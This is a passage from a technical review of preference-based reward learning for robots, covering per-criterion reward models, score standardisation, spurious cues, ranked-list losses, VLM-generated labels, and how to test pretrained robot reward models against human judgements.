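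The same argument applies across tasks. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning humanoid robots that pools the labels from all tasks to train a single reward model, so what the model learns about grasp quality, smoothness and safety on one task can carry over to others. Torne and colleagues give separate training settings for each task, which suggests that they trained a new reward model each time. If so, their reward model for the shorts task could not use what the toast model learned about smoothness.

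If the criteria are few and fixed, a simpler reward model can have a separate output, or head, for each one. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this design, with shared layers, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. It had three objectives: following the commanded velocity, staying stable and moving smoothly. A language model, GPT-5-mini, supplied all the preferences from numerical records of the robot's movement.

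Chen and colleagues checked the language model's answers on 100 pairs of rollouts against a reward function written by experts. When one prompt asked for a single ranking on all the objectives combined, the model was right 63% of the time. When one prompt asked for a separate ranking on each objective, without repeated queries, it was right 67% of the time on velocity and stability and 98% on smoothness. With a separate prompt for each objective and a majority vote over repeated answers, accuracy was 88% on velocity, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. The single ranking isn't exactly comparable with the others, because it was checked against the full expert reward and they were checked against parts of it. Asking for separate rankings therefore seems to have helped most with smoothness, while the further gains on velocity and stability came from separate prompts, repeated queries or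 both.

For walking, the reward at each step was the change in a weighted sum of the three scores since the previous step. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat or wavy ground. For stairs and obstacles, they raised the smoothness weight to 0.25. The resulting policies followed commands about as well as policies trained on the expert reward, and sometimes better.

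Separate heads prevent the model from mixing up the criteria or ignoring which one was requested. But if someone later wants the robot to walk quietly, researchers have to add a head and train it on new judgements. A model that takes text can accept the new phrase immediately, though its score may not reflect how quietly the robot walks.

### Scoring a criterion that was not in the training data

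Suppose someone asks the toast model about "keeping crumbs off the table", and no annotator ever used such a phrase. A sensible score depends on several conditions:

- The model must connect the phrase with something it can recognise. This is easy for "speedy" after training on "speed". For crumbs, it must still have its pretrained knowledge of what crumbs look like, and must apply it to a score that was never trained on them.
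- The images must contain the information. This model could not score noise, for instance, because it receives no sound.
- The wording must make clear which direction is better. "Jerky motion" does not.
- Training must have taught the model to use the phrase at all. If the rollout that wins on one criterion usually wins on all the others, the model can ignore the text and still predict most answers. Pairs with conflicting winners, like the two table settings, are therefore the most useful for teaching it to distinguish criteria.

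Torne and colleagues report no test on a criterion absent from training. Their policies' success is not such a test, because they chose the policies' criteria from labels already in the data. Their simulated tasks did not use text, and the reward model for those tasks had a fixed head for each criterion, much like Chen and colleagues' model. It was trained from scratch on the simulator's numerical state. The simulated results therefore support using separate scores for separate criteria, but they are not evidence about reading criteria as text.

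The best evidence that a reward model can follow new criteria comes from chatbots. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles for judging answers, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They trained a model on 150 and tested it on the other 50. It ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the model they started from. The correct order was the consensus of four language models, and two people checked it.

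The training method mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing out its reasoning and producing good rankings. When they instead trained it to imitate correct evaluations from the same data, its accuracy on new principles fell to 62.3%, lower than before any training. They attribute this to memorisation. FPL uses neither method. Its model learns from comparisons and outputs a number without any reasoning, so it is hard to say which result is more relevant to it. Its toast data also covers far fewer criteria.

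VLMs don't reliably distinguish criteria without specific training. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on comparing written answers about images, one criterion at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the same family as FPL's reward model, agreed with people 54% of the time on open-ended questions, where chance is 50%. Even the best model, o4-mini, was right on every criterion for only 33% of these questions. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by discarding pairs on which three strong models agreed and keeping mostly pairs where different criteria favoured different answers. Newer models may well do better.

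Xiong and colleagues also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained as judges, mainly on overall preferences. These judges averaged only 55–56% accuracy on individual criteria. On open-ended questions where people's preferences conflicted, the original model gave different answers for at least one conflicting pair of criteria 36% of the time. One of the trained judges did so only 17% of the time, while the other two improved somewhat on the original. Overall labels are evidently a poor way to teach a model about separate criteria, which is a good reason to collect judgements as FPL does. Before using the model's scores for a criterion with no labels, it would be prudent to check its accuracy against a few dozen newly collected judgements.

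### Scale and offset

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each criterion has its own arbitrary zero point. A rollout that scores 3 for both speed and hygiene therefore isn't necessarily equally good on both. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that such scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training.

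The size of the score differences isn't fully determined either. If people's preferences on a criterion never conflict, the model can always reduce the loss by moving the scores of winners and losers further apart, so the scale depends on when training stops. Validation accuracy can't determine the scale, because it measures only whether the order is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on the squared scores in their analysis, which guarantees a single best solution.

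Torne and colleagues deal with both problems by standardising the scores. They score every rollout in the dataset on criterion $l$, calculate the mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $s_l$, and replace each score with

$$z(\tau \mid l) = \frac{r_\phi(\tau \mid l) - \mu_l}{s_l}.$$

A value of 1.0 means one standard deviation better than the average recorded rollout. The researchers round these values to one decimal place and write them into the policy's instructions, for example "speed: 0.5".

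Standardising each criterion's scores makes them easy to use but discards their original spread. Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2 for speed and 0.2 for hygiene. A rollout one standard deviation above average would win a comparison with an average rollout 88% of the time on speed, but only 55% of the time on hygiene. After standardisation, both rollouts score 1.0. If all the recorded rollouts are about equally hygienic, the hygiene scores may be mostly noise, which standardisation enlarges to the same scale as real differences in speed. Reporting each criterion's validation accuracy and raw standard deviation alongside the standardised scores would help reveal such cases.

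The values also depend on the dataset. Adding better rollouts raises the average, so a rollout has to be better to score 1.0 on "alignment of final fold" in the third round than in the first. Standardisation does not establish how much speed people would give up for better hygiene, either.

### Spurious cues and stated reasons

A reward model can also predict people's choices from an irrelevant feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so a model that has learned to reward red predicts every choice correctly. If the large box is blue and the small one red, the model gives the small box the higher reward.

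Naming the criterion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If every rollout with the spatula were recorded in brighter light, FPL's model could learn to score "hygiene" by brightness. Validation accuracy would still be high as long as the held-out recordings had the same pattern.

The remedy of Hwang and colleagues is to collect a reason with each preference, such as "because the cube is larger". Their reward model turns a rollout into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$, and the reward is the product $\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta$. A frozen language model turns the reason into a third vector, $\psi$. The method then splits the rollout's vector into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

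$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}^{\top}\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}^{\top}\theta$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. A second term, $(r_{\perp}(\tau_A) - r_{\perp}(\tau_B))^2$, penalises any difference in $r_{\perp}$ between the two rollouts. A third term prevents $r_{\parallel}$ from becoming the entire reward.

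As a simplified example, suppose the vectors have two entries, the first for size and the second for redness, with $\theta = (1, 1)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$. A rollout with the large red box has the vector $(2, 3)$ and one with the small blue box has $(1, 0)$. Their rewards are 5 and 1, so the order is right, but colour accounts for three of the four points of difference. If the colours are swapped, the vectors become $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and the small box gets the higher reward, 4 to 2. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be small for the original scores. The second term adds a penalty of $3^2 = 9$, which pushes the model to stop rewarding colour, while the first term pushes it to widen the gap in size.

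Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator where a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for some tasks and always blue for others. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward model still preferred the correct rollout when the task was to pick up the cube and the input consisted of images:

| Training method | Trained on two tasks | Trained on four tasks |
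|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an additional training target | 29% | 81% |
| Reward split along the reason | 71% | 96% |

All of these models were at least 84% accurate with the original colours, so an ordinary validation set would barely have revealed the problem. The model that scored 17% did far worse than chance because it was judging by colour. Training on four tasks improved accuracy even without reasons, presumably because no single colour was right in all four. The method also usually improved accuracy when the inputs were numerical states instead of images, but on one of the four tasks it was slightly less accurate than training on comparisons alone (86% against 91%).

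Annotators may not need to explain every choice. In the version with numerical states and two tasks, accuracy on picking up the cube was 82% with a reason for every comparison, 78% with reasons for a quarter of them and 60% with none. Using 16 paraphrases instead of a single sentence raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. After training on three tasks that involved pushing or carrying a puck, the method was 66% accurate on a fourth, compared with 55% for comparisons alone. This test applied familiar reasons to a new task, which is easier than scoring a new criterion.

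All these tests were in simulation, where a program generated the preferences and reasons from the true reward. People's reasons are less reliable. An annotator may write "because it was faster" while also caring that no plates broke. The second term then trains the model to treat the two rollouts as equally good in every other respect. Hwang and colleagues offer a milder version of the term, which requires only that the stated reason account for more of the preference than everything else. It worked less well than the original on the cubes, where size was the only reason, but better in a test with several reasons and a misleading background colour.

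FPL could use reasons to make a criterion more precise, for example "hygiene, because the fingers touched the toast". An easier precaution is to record some validation rollouts in which cues the reward model is likely to pick up on, such as the lighting or the colour of the plate, no longer match the preferred behaviour.

### Learning from ranked lists

Annotators could also rank several rollouts at once. The usual model for this is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the items, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For $K$ rollouts ranked from $\tau_1$ (best) to $\tau_K$ (worst) on criterion $l$, the probability of the ranking is

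$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K \mid l) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(\tau_k \mid l)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(\tau_j \mid l)}}.$$

With two rollouts, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. If three rollouts score 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67 and the second-best then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the order that matches the scores has a probability of 0.49. Researchers can also break a ranking into pairs, which gives ten pairs for five rollouts, and use the ordinary pairwise loss.

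Evidence is mixed on whether lists produce better reward models than pairs. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a VLM rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The best Plackett-Luce policies opened a drawer in 86% of attempts, closed a door in 54% and pressed a button in 41%. With simple pairwise comparisons, the figures were 89%, 39% and 38%. Each method had only five training runs, and success varied widely between them. Katkuri and colleagues also compared the Plackett-Luce loss with breaking the same rankings into pairs, and found no differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the chatbot experiments of Yu and colleagues, however, replacing lists with pairs reduced accuracy on new principles from 81.9% to 73.2%.

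For human annotators, the main benefit of ranking lists is spending less time watching videos. Ranking five rollouts gives ten comparisons per criterion from five videos, whereas ten separate pairs would require twenty viewings. But the ten comparisons aren't independent, and misjudging one rollout can make up to four of them wrong. Annotators would also struggle to remember five recordings, each a minute long, well enough to rank them on ten criteria. Lists are therefore more promising for short tasks with few criteria, such as plating toast, than for folding shorts.

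## Getting by with few human labels

Ranked lists save some viewing time, but Torne and colleagues still collected about 1,477 judgements for toast alone. Researchers can manage with fewer in three main ways: pick the pairs that will teach the reward model most, let a VLM label most pairs and ask people about the rest, or have a VLM write the scores and use a few human choices to select among them. Each one leaves more of the work to models, so people see fewer of the models' mistakes.

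### Choosing which pairs to show

Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that the answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information. An answer the reward model could already predict carries less. Active learning means choosing the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Sadigh and colleagues did this for simple reward functions. With neural networks, researchers usually keep a set of reward models that all fit the answers so far and look for pairs on which the models disagree.

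One way to score a pair $Q$ is its information gain:

$$I(Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the annotator's answer and $\theta$ is one of the reward models in the set. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is one bit for a 50–50 prediction and zero for a certain one. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions.

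Suppose half the models give the first rollout a 95% chance of winning on hygiene and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Each model is nearly certain, so the second term is only 0.29 bits and the gain is 0.71 bits. For two almost identical rollouts where every model predicts 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. A rule that used only the first term would rate the two pairs equally, although annotators could only guess which of the near-identical rollouts was better.

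Zhou and Biyik compared this rule with two others on 12 simulated tasks, with a budget of 60 answers per task and five ways of representing the reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five. The practical benefit was less clear, because policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well with all five methods. A program generated most of the answers. When they used answers from many crowdworkers instead, none of the methods predicted the answers well, because the workers' preferences conflicted. Zhou and Biyik's own method assumes a single annotator.

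Other methods change what people are asked. *CRED* (2026) generates new environments in which people's answers would be more informative. In a scene with nothing fragile, for example, no pair of rollouts will show how much someone values care. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that people always consider everything that matters to them. Its model of the annotator has a separate number for how strongly each feature influences each answer, and the robot directs the person's attention to particular features. This is similar to naming a criterion, but the robot chooses the criterion.

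With open-set preferences, a pair's information gain depends on the criterion, so the same pair may be useful for speed and useless for hygiene. The calculation can include only criteria that somebody has already named. If a robot does something new and objectionable that every reward model ignores, the gain may be close to zero, and then no annotator will see the behaviour. It is therefore sensible to choose some pairs at random. Random pairs are also needed for validation, because accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

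### Letting a VLM label the pairs

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) replaces the human annotators entirely with a vision-language model (VLM). While the policy trains, the system picks random pairs of camera images. The VLM describes how well each image meets a written goal, and a second prompt turns this description into a label (first image, second image or no difference). The system drops the pairs with no difference and trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the rest. On seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, this worked better than asking the VLM for a numerical score. However, single images show only the state of the task and not how the robot reached it.

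Labels from VLMs can also be poor. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested two small VLMs on seven simulated tasks, with 10,000 comparisons each. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, where always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. One of the models preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Adding a reward learned from such labels to the true success signal helped on two of five tasks but hindered learning a good policy on the other three.

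Their remedy was to reward only changes in the learned score. If $\Phi(s)$ is the score of a state $s$, a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards. Over a whole rollout these terms cancel, so the labels, whether right or wrong, cannot change which policy is best. Wrong labels only slow down learning. But the method needs a trustworthy success signal to begin with. If that signal ignores gentleness, the extra reward will not make a gentle policy the best one.

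### Sending the doubtful pairs to a person

If the reward is to express preferences that no success signal contains, somebody has to correct the labels. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Preference VLM*. Their system, PrefVLM, handles each pair of short clips as follows:

1. A model similar to CLIP measures how well each image matches the task description. The clip with the higher total gets the provisional label "better".
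2. The system computes $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the current reward model gives to this label.
3. If the result is low, the two models agree and the system keeps the label.
4. If it is above 6.9, the reward model gives the label a chance of less than one in 1,000, and the system reverses the label.
5. Pairs in between are uncertain. The system sends a random selection of them to a person, within a fixed budget.

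The threshold for keeping a label is loose early in training and becomes stricter. The person's answers train both the reward model and a few layers added to the image-text model, so the provisional labels improve.

On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels performed as well as PEBBLE, an earlier method without a VLM, did with 2,000. After PrefVLM had adapted to a related task, 500 labels were enough. Sending uncertain pairs to the person worked better than sending random ones. Using the filter without any human labels made performance worse, because the reward model learned the VLM's errors and the filter then reinforced them.

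The same group extended the approach to eight tasks in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). The new system, ROVED, uses the same rule but can send the doubtful pairs to either a person or a large VLM. It needed 50% fewer answers than PEBBLE on most tasks and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. With an image-text model already adapted to a related task, the reduction was 75–90%, and in the best case 2,500 answers were as effective as 25,000. When Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the person, the system needed half as many queries as RL-VLM-F.

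These savings may not carry over to human annotators. Neither paper describes recruiting any, and experiments of this kind often generate the labels with a program that compares the true rewards. The task descriptions are also phrases such as "push and close a drawer", so the labels are about progress on the task rather than how the robot does it.

The rule for deferring to a person also misses pairs on which both models are confidently wrong, because it detects only disagreement between them. For example, if both have learned to favour the faster rollout, they will choose it even when the robot drops the plates, and no person will check the pair.

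### Avoiding pairs that the VLM cannot judge

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels and aims to reduce the time spent querying the VLM. The VLM can abstain from a comparison, which happens often when two images look alike, so *SPEAR* trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer. Each pair's score is the predicted probability of an answer multiplied by the information gain.

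To reach a 30% success rate at opening a simulated drawer, SPEAR used 960 queries and RL-VLM-F used 1,640. The VLM declined 29.6% of SPEAR's queries and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's, leaving 676 and 729 usable answers respectively. Most of the reduction in queries therefore came from asking fewer unanswerable questions, and little from getting more informative answers. Training time fell from 13.6 to 9.1 hours. In a separate test with a simulated labeller, final success on the drawer was 14.0% when pairs were chosen at random, 21.0% when they were chosen by information gain alone, 69.7% by predicted answerability alone and 80.7% by both.

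With SPEAR, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. An eight-billion-parameter VLM made all the comparisons, and people only had to put the objects back between attempts. This is good evidence that a reward model can be trained without human labels for tasks with a visible goal.

VLMs seem less reliable for judging the finer points of behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested five VLMs on pairs of frames from the same recording. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the VLMs declined 76% of the comparisons and got only 61.5% of the rest right. When the frames were more than ten steps apart, accuracy was above 97%. SPEAR avoids the close pairs, but some preferences depend on differences this small, such as a finger brushing the toast or a small wrinkle in a pair of shorts. If some human time is available, people could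 label the pairs that the VLM is likely to decline.

### Selecting among machine-written scores

The reward model in *CLIFT* uses still less human time. The researchers trained a humanoid robot to pack a box, insert a bottle into a carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. They built the reward model in five steps:

1. They pooled human-controlled demonstrations, including failed attempts, with rollouts from the robot's first policy, and drew 100 pairs.
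2. One expert watched each pair side by side from three camera angles and chose the rollout that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact.
3. For each rollout, GPT-5.5 received the task description, a rubric, a list of hard failures and the video frames in shuffled order. The rubric gives milestones with scores from 0 to 100. A hard failure visible in a frame sets that frame's score to zero. GPT-5.5 scored every frame, and repeated this 12 times with some randomness, which produced 12 candidate score sequences.
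4. The researchers kept one candidate per rollout, chosen so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.
5. They trained Qwen3-VL, a smaller VLM, to predict the selected scores from 32 frames per rollout and the task instruction. This single model then scored all later rollouts on all three tasks.

To see how step 4 works, suppose the robot passes the plate cleanly in rollout A but knocks it against the table in rollout B, and the expert prefers A. To keep the example small, there are four frames, two candidates for A, and three candidates for B.

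| Candidate | Frame scores | Total | How it treats the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 30, 60, 90 | 180 | Steady progress |
| A2 | 0, 20, 50, 80 | 150 | Steady progress, scored lower |
| B1 | 0, 50, 80, 100 | 230 | Misses the knock |
| B2 | 0, 0, 60, 100 | 160 | Gives zero for the knock |
| B3 | 0, 40, 50, 40 | 130 | Misses the knock, undervalues the finished handover |

The expert's choice rules out B1, which has a higher total than both candidates for A. It allows A1 with B2, A1 with B3, and A2 with B3. Only the first combination penalises the knock. The other two rank the rollouts correctly for the wrong reason, and would teach the reward model that a finished handover is worth little. If the expert also preferred B to a failed rollout with a total of 145, that would rule out B3 and leave only A1 with B2.

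CLIFT's 100 pairs contain about 200 different rollouts, so hardly any rollout appears in two pairs. With 12 candidates for each rollout, a pair has 144 possible combinations and only one human answer to select among them. Almost any set of scores would include a combination that agrees with the expert. Even if the totals were random numbers, the chance that all 144 combinations contradicted the expert would be about one in 2.7 million, because every candidate for the preferred rollout would have to score below every candidate for the other. Agreement with the expert after selection is therefore no evidence that the scores are good. Testing the scores would require pairs that weren't used in the selection, and CLIFT reports no such test. The robot's success rate did rise when it trained on these scores, but this doesn't show whether they captured smooth motion or safe contact.

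The 100 human answers carry at most 100 bits, while Qwen3-VL trains on about 6,400 frame scores, so most of what the reward model learns must come from GPT-5.5's interpretation of the rubric. Reusing each rollout in several pairs would make the human answers more useful.

### How open-ended a rubric is

A rubric is more open than a fixed set of categories in that it can contain anything its writer can put into words. But the writer has to think of every criterion in advance, and the expert who compares the rollouts can't add any. CLIFT's finished reward model also gives only one score per frame, so a user who cares more about speed would need a new rubric and a new reward model. FPL's model can score speed and hygiene separately.

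The format also excludes some criteria. GPT-5.5 is prompted to ignore the order of the frames and judge each by its visual content, presumably so that it doesn't assume later frames deserve higher scores. Single frames don't show smoothness, so it can influence the scores mainly through the expert's 100 choices. A hard failure cancels only the score of the frame it appears in. If a knife points at a guest in two frames out of 32, the rollout keeps its score for the other 30.

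Written descriptions may not help much. In *Position*, an argument for collecting more recordings of bad robot behaviour, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used GPT-5 to score real rollouts and compared the rankings with those of human evaluators. Adding written descriptions of typical failures to the prompt made little or no difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects. For harder tasks such as pouring and using tools, the researchers also had to include examples of how to score a bad rollout moment by moment, which improved accuracy by about 10%. They obtained these example scores by sampling ten versions and keeping one that matched the human preference, an idea that CLIFT's selection step builds on. These results suggest that a sentence such as "do not knock the plate" is not enough unless the VLM is also shown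 what a knock looks like and how much it should lower the score.

Relying on one expert has the advantage that the 100 choices reflect a single standard, but nobody can tell which of those choices other people would make. If this expert tolerates a fast handover that would alarm the owner of the plates, the reward model will not penalise it either, on any task or in any later round of training.

### Whether a model can stand in for people

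All the methods that use machine labels assume that a model's choices resemble people's. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this for companion robots in *InterSocialBench*. They wrote 210 household scenarios in which several of 18 robot behaviours, such as comforting someone, keeping quiet company or going to recharge, would be reasonable. One hundred people each judged about 40 scenarios, marking behaviours as appropriate or inappropriate and picking the one they would most like. Seven language models answered all 210 scenarios under each of 16 personality descriptions, which gave 23,520 responses.

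Even with these personalities, the models' choices varied much less than people's. With equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviours per scenario, and the models between 2.06 and 3.46. The entropy of the choices was 1.72 bits for people, equivalent to an even split among 3.3 behaviours, and 0.62 to 1.32 bits for the models, equivalent to an even split among 1.5 to 2.5.

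The models were reasonably good at predicting a typical answer. When the 16 personalities of GPT-5.6-sol voted, the winner matched an individual's first choice 41.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for random guessing. The best possible single answer for each scenario, the most popular human choice, would have matched only 49.1% of the time. People had marked the winning behaviour as inappropriate in 11.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% for one picked at random.

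Some of the variety in the human answers is probably noise. Each questionnaire repeated one scenario, and only 43 of 99 people made the same first choice both times. The scenarios were short texts in Chinese about what a robot should do, not videos of how it moves. The 16 invented personalities are not a sample of the population, so other prompts might produce more variety. Still, the gap is large and appeared in all seven models.

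A reward model trained on such labels will be too confident. Suppose 60% of people would choose the quick table setting over the gentle one, but a VLM chooses it every time. The preferences of the other 40% are then missing from the data, and nothing stops training from pushing the two scores further apart. PrefVLM and ROVED would not ask a person to label this pair, because the VLM and the reward model agree on it. Showing several people a random sample of the confidently labelled pairs would reveal such cases, but would use up a few of the human labels saved.

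## Pretrained robot reward models and how to test them

Another way to save labels is to start from a reward model already trained on many robots and tasks. RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models, three examples from early 2026, each take images and a written task, but their developers trained them mainly to recognise progress and completion. Anyone who also cares how the robot does the task has to adapt them, and should test the adapted model before a policy learns from it.

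### What each model scores

Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to give a whole rollout a score from 1 to 5 based on its final state. A 1 means no visible change towards the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met. Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Because demonstrations nearly always succeed, the researchers had to create examples with lower scores. They had language models write new instructions for some videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. Real failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several institutions run policies on robots and score the results. The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples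 with scores checked by a person.

On the test set, RoboReward's eight-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 VLMs. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. Accuracy varied between robots, and RoboReward's average error on one two-armed robot was 1.39. Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward's scores for reinforcement learning on a real arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Success reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, but only 10% and 45% with Gemini's scores.

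Robometer gives a score to every frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained it on over a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The loss has three parts:

- **Progress:** in a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$.
- **Success:** the target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier ones.
- **Comparison:** the model receives two videos and predicts which one better fulfils the instruction.

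The comparisons make failed attempts usable for training, because it is hard to say how much progress a robot has made at each moment of a failed attempt but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. Liang and colleagues created the pairs automatically by matching successes with failures, the right task with a different one, and normal videos with partly reversed ones.

On 976 new rollouts, Robometer scored a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.64, and the better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if a model ranks rollouts of the same task perfectly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. Without ties, these scores would mean that the models ordered 82% and 75% of pairs correctly. Robometer scored only 0.31 when trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons raised its score to 0.54, and also adding failures raised it to 0.64.

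Robometer also worked better than RoboReward's smaller model as a reward for training a real arm. Success rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer, but reached only 55% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its highest score to unrelated behaviour, including doing the requested action to the wrong object.

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three separately trained models to produce rewards. One picks out which of two frames is closer to the goal, another estimates progress from a single frame in steps of 0.1, and the third classifies whether the task is complete. Their training labels are also based on time, with later frames counted as further along. During reinforcement learning, the system queries one of these models every ten steps and reuses its output in between. A progress estimate takes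 about 0.4 seconds, while a comparison takes about seven seconds because the model first writes out its reasoning.

On simulated tasks, the progress model raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. Robometer reached 57.4%, while RoboReward's larger model reduced success to 53.4%. These differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so the ranking could easily change with another run. They also used the progress scores to select real rollouts for the policy to imitate. This improved performance on all four tasks, including opening a drawer, where success rose from 46.7% to 61.7%. Selecting rollouts with the original VLM instead reduced success on the drawer task to 18.3%.

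### Adapting a progress model to named criteria

These training labels contain very little information about how the robot performs a task. If the quick and the gentle table settings were both demonstrations, Robometer's progress target would be 0.5 halfway through each video and 1 at the end, and both would score 5 on RoboReward's rubric.

A progress reward can even favour the rougher rollout if it finishes sooner. Suppose an episode always lasts ten steps and the reward at each step is the fraction of the task completed so far. A robot that advances steadily and finishes at step ten earns $0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0 = 5.5$. One that advances steadily, finishes at step five and then waits earns 8. Training would therefore push the policy to hurry, even if people would prefer it to move more slowly.

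Stating the desired manner in the instruction may not change how current models score the behaviour. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot that was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, yet all three reward models they tested gave high scores. They did not test RoboReward or Robometer.

It would be better to train the model further on judgements about named criteria. For Robometer, this would involve several changes:

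1. Add the criterion to the text input, for example "put the toast on the plate; hygiene".
2. Add a new output for each frame and train it with FPL's loss. Robometer's existing comparison output processes two videos together, so it can't score a single rollout, and its progress output has the wrong target.
3. Leave the automatic pairs out of this training. A reversed video of a hygienic rollout is no less hygienic, and a robot can do the wrong task very gently.
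4. Use more frames. Robometer was trained on eight per video, whereas FPL's reward model receives 20 moments.

Robometer seems easy to adapt. Liang and colleagues used a single GPU to train it further on about 11,000 rollouts from a dataset of robot failures, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. Its $\tau$ rose from 0.44 to 0.79, whereas the VLM it was built from reached only 0.07 with the same training. However, that dataset was still about success and failure. Training to score progress may also have made Robometer insensitive to how a task is done, much as one of the judges tested by Xiong and colleagues became worse at separating criteria after training on overall preferences. A fair test would train both Robometer and the original VLM on the same judgements.

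### Agreement with people on held-out pairs

The basic test is whether the reward model ranks new rollouts as people do. If $P_l$ is the set of held-out pairs for which people stated a preference on criterion $l$, the accuracy is

$$A_l = \frac{1}{|P_l|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_l}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r_i-r_j)=\operatorname{sign}(y_i-y_j)\big],$$

where $r_i$ is the model's score for rollout $i$ and $y_i - y_j$ is positive if people preferred $i$ to $j$. The term in the sum is 1 when the model and the people agree and 0 when they don't, so guessing gives about 50%.

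Tian and colleagues used this measure, without separate criteria, on RoboArena rollouts that human evaluators had scored. The three reward models ranked 72–77% of pairs the same way as the evaluators for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Reporting accuracy for each task and criterion is useful because an average over all tasks would have hidden this drop.

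Another common test checks whether a model's scores rise steadily over the course of a successful video. This mostly shows that the model can follow the task. Liang and colleagues found that scores had a correlation with time of 0.93 after training on progress alone and 0.94 with the full method, although the full method was twice as good at ranking rollouts.

A useful test of agreement with people also needs some care in choosing the data:

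- **Keep rollouts separate.** If a rollout appears in both the training and test pairs, the model may simply remember it. Lee and colleagues went further and kept task descriptions separate as well.
- **Include pairs in which both rollouts succeed.** Otherwise, a model that recognises only success may appear to understand hygiene.
- **Compare with simple rules.** If ranking by video length or by Robometer's progress score predicts "hygiene" equally well, the new training has probably added little.
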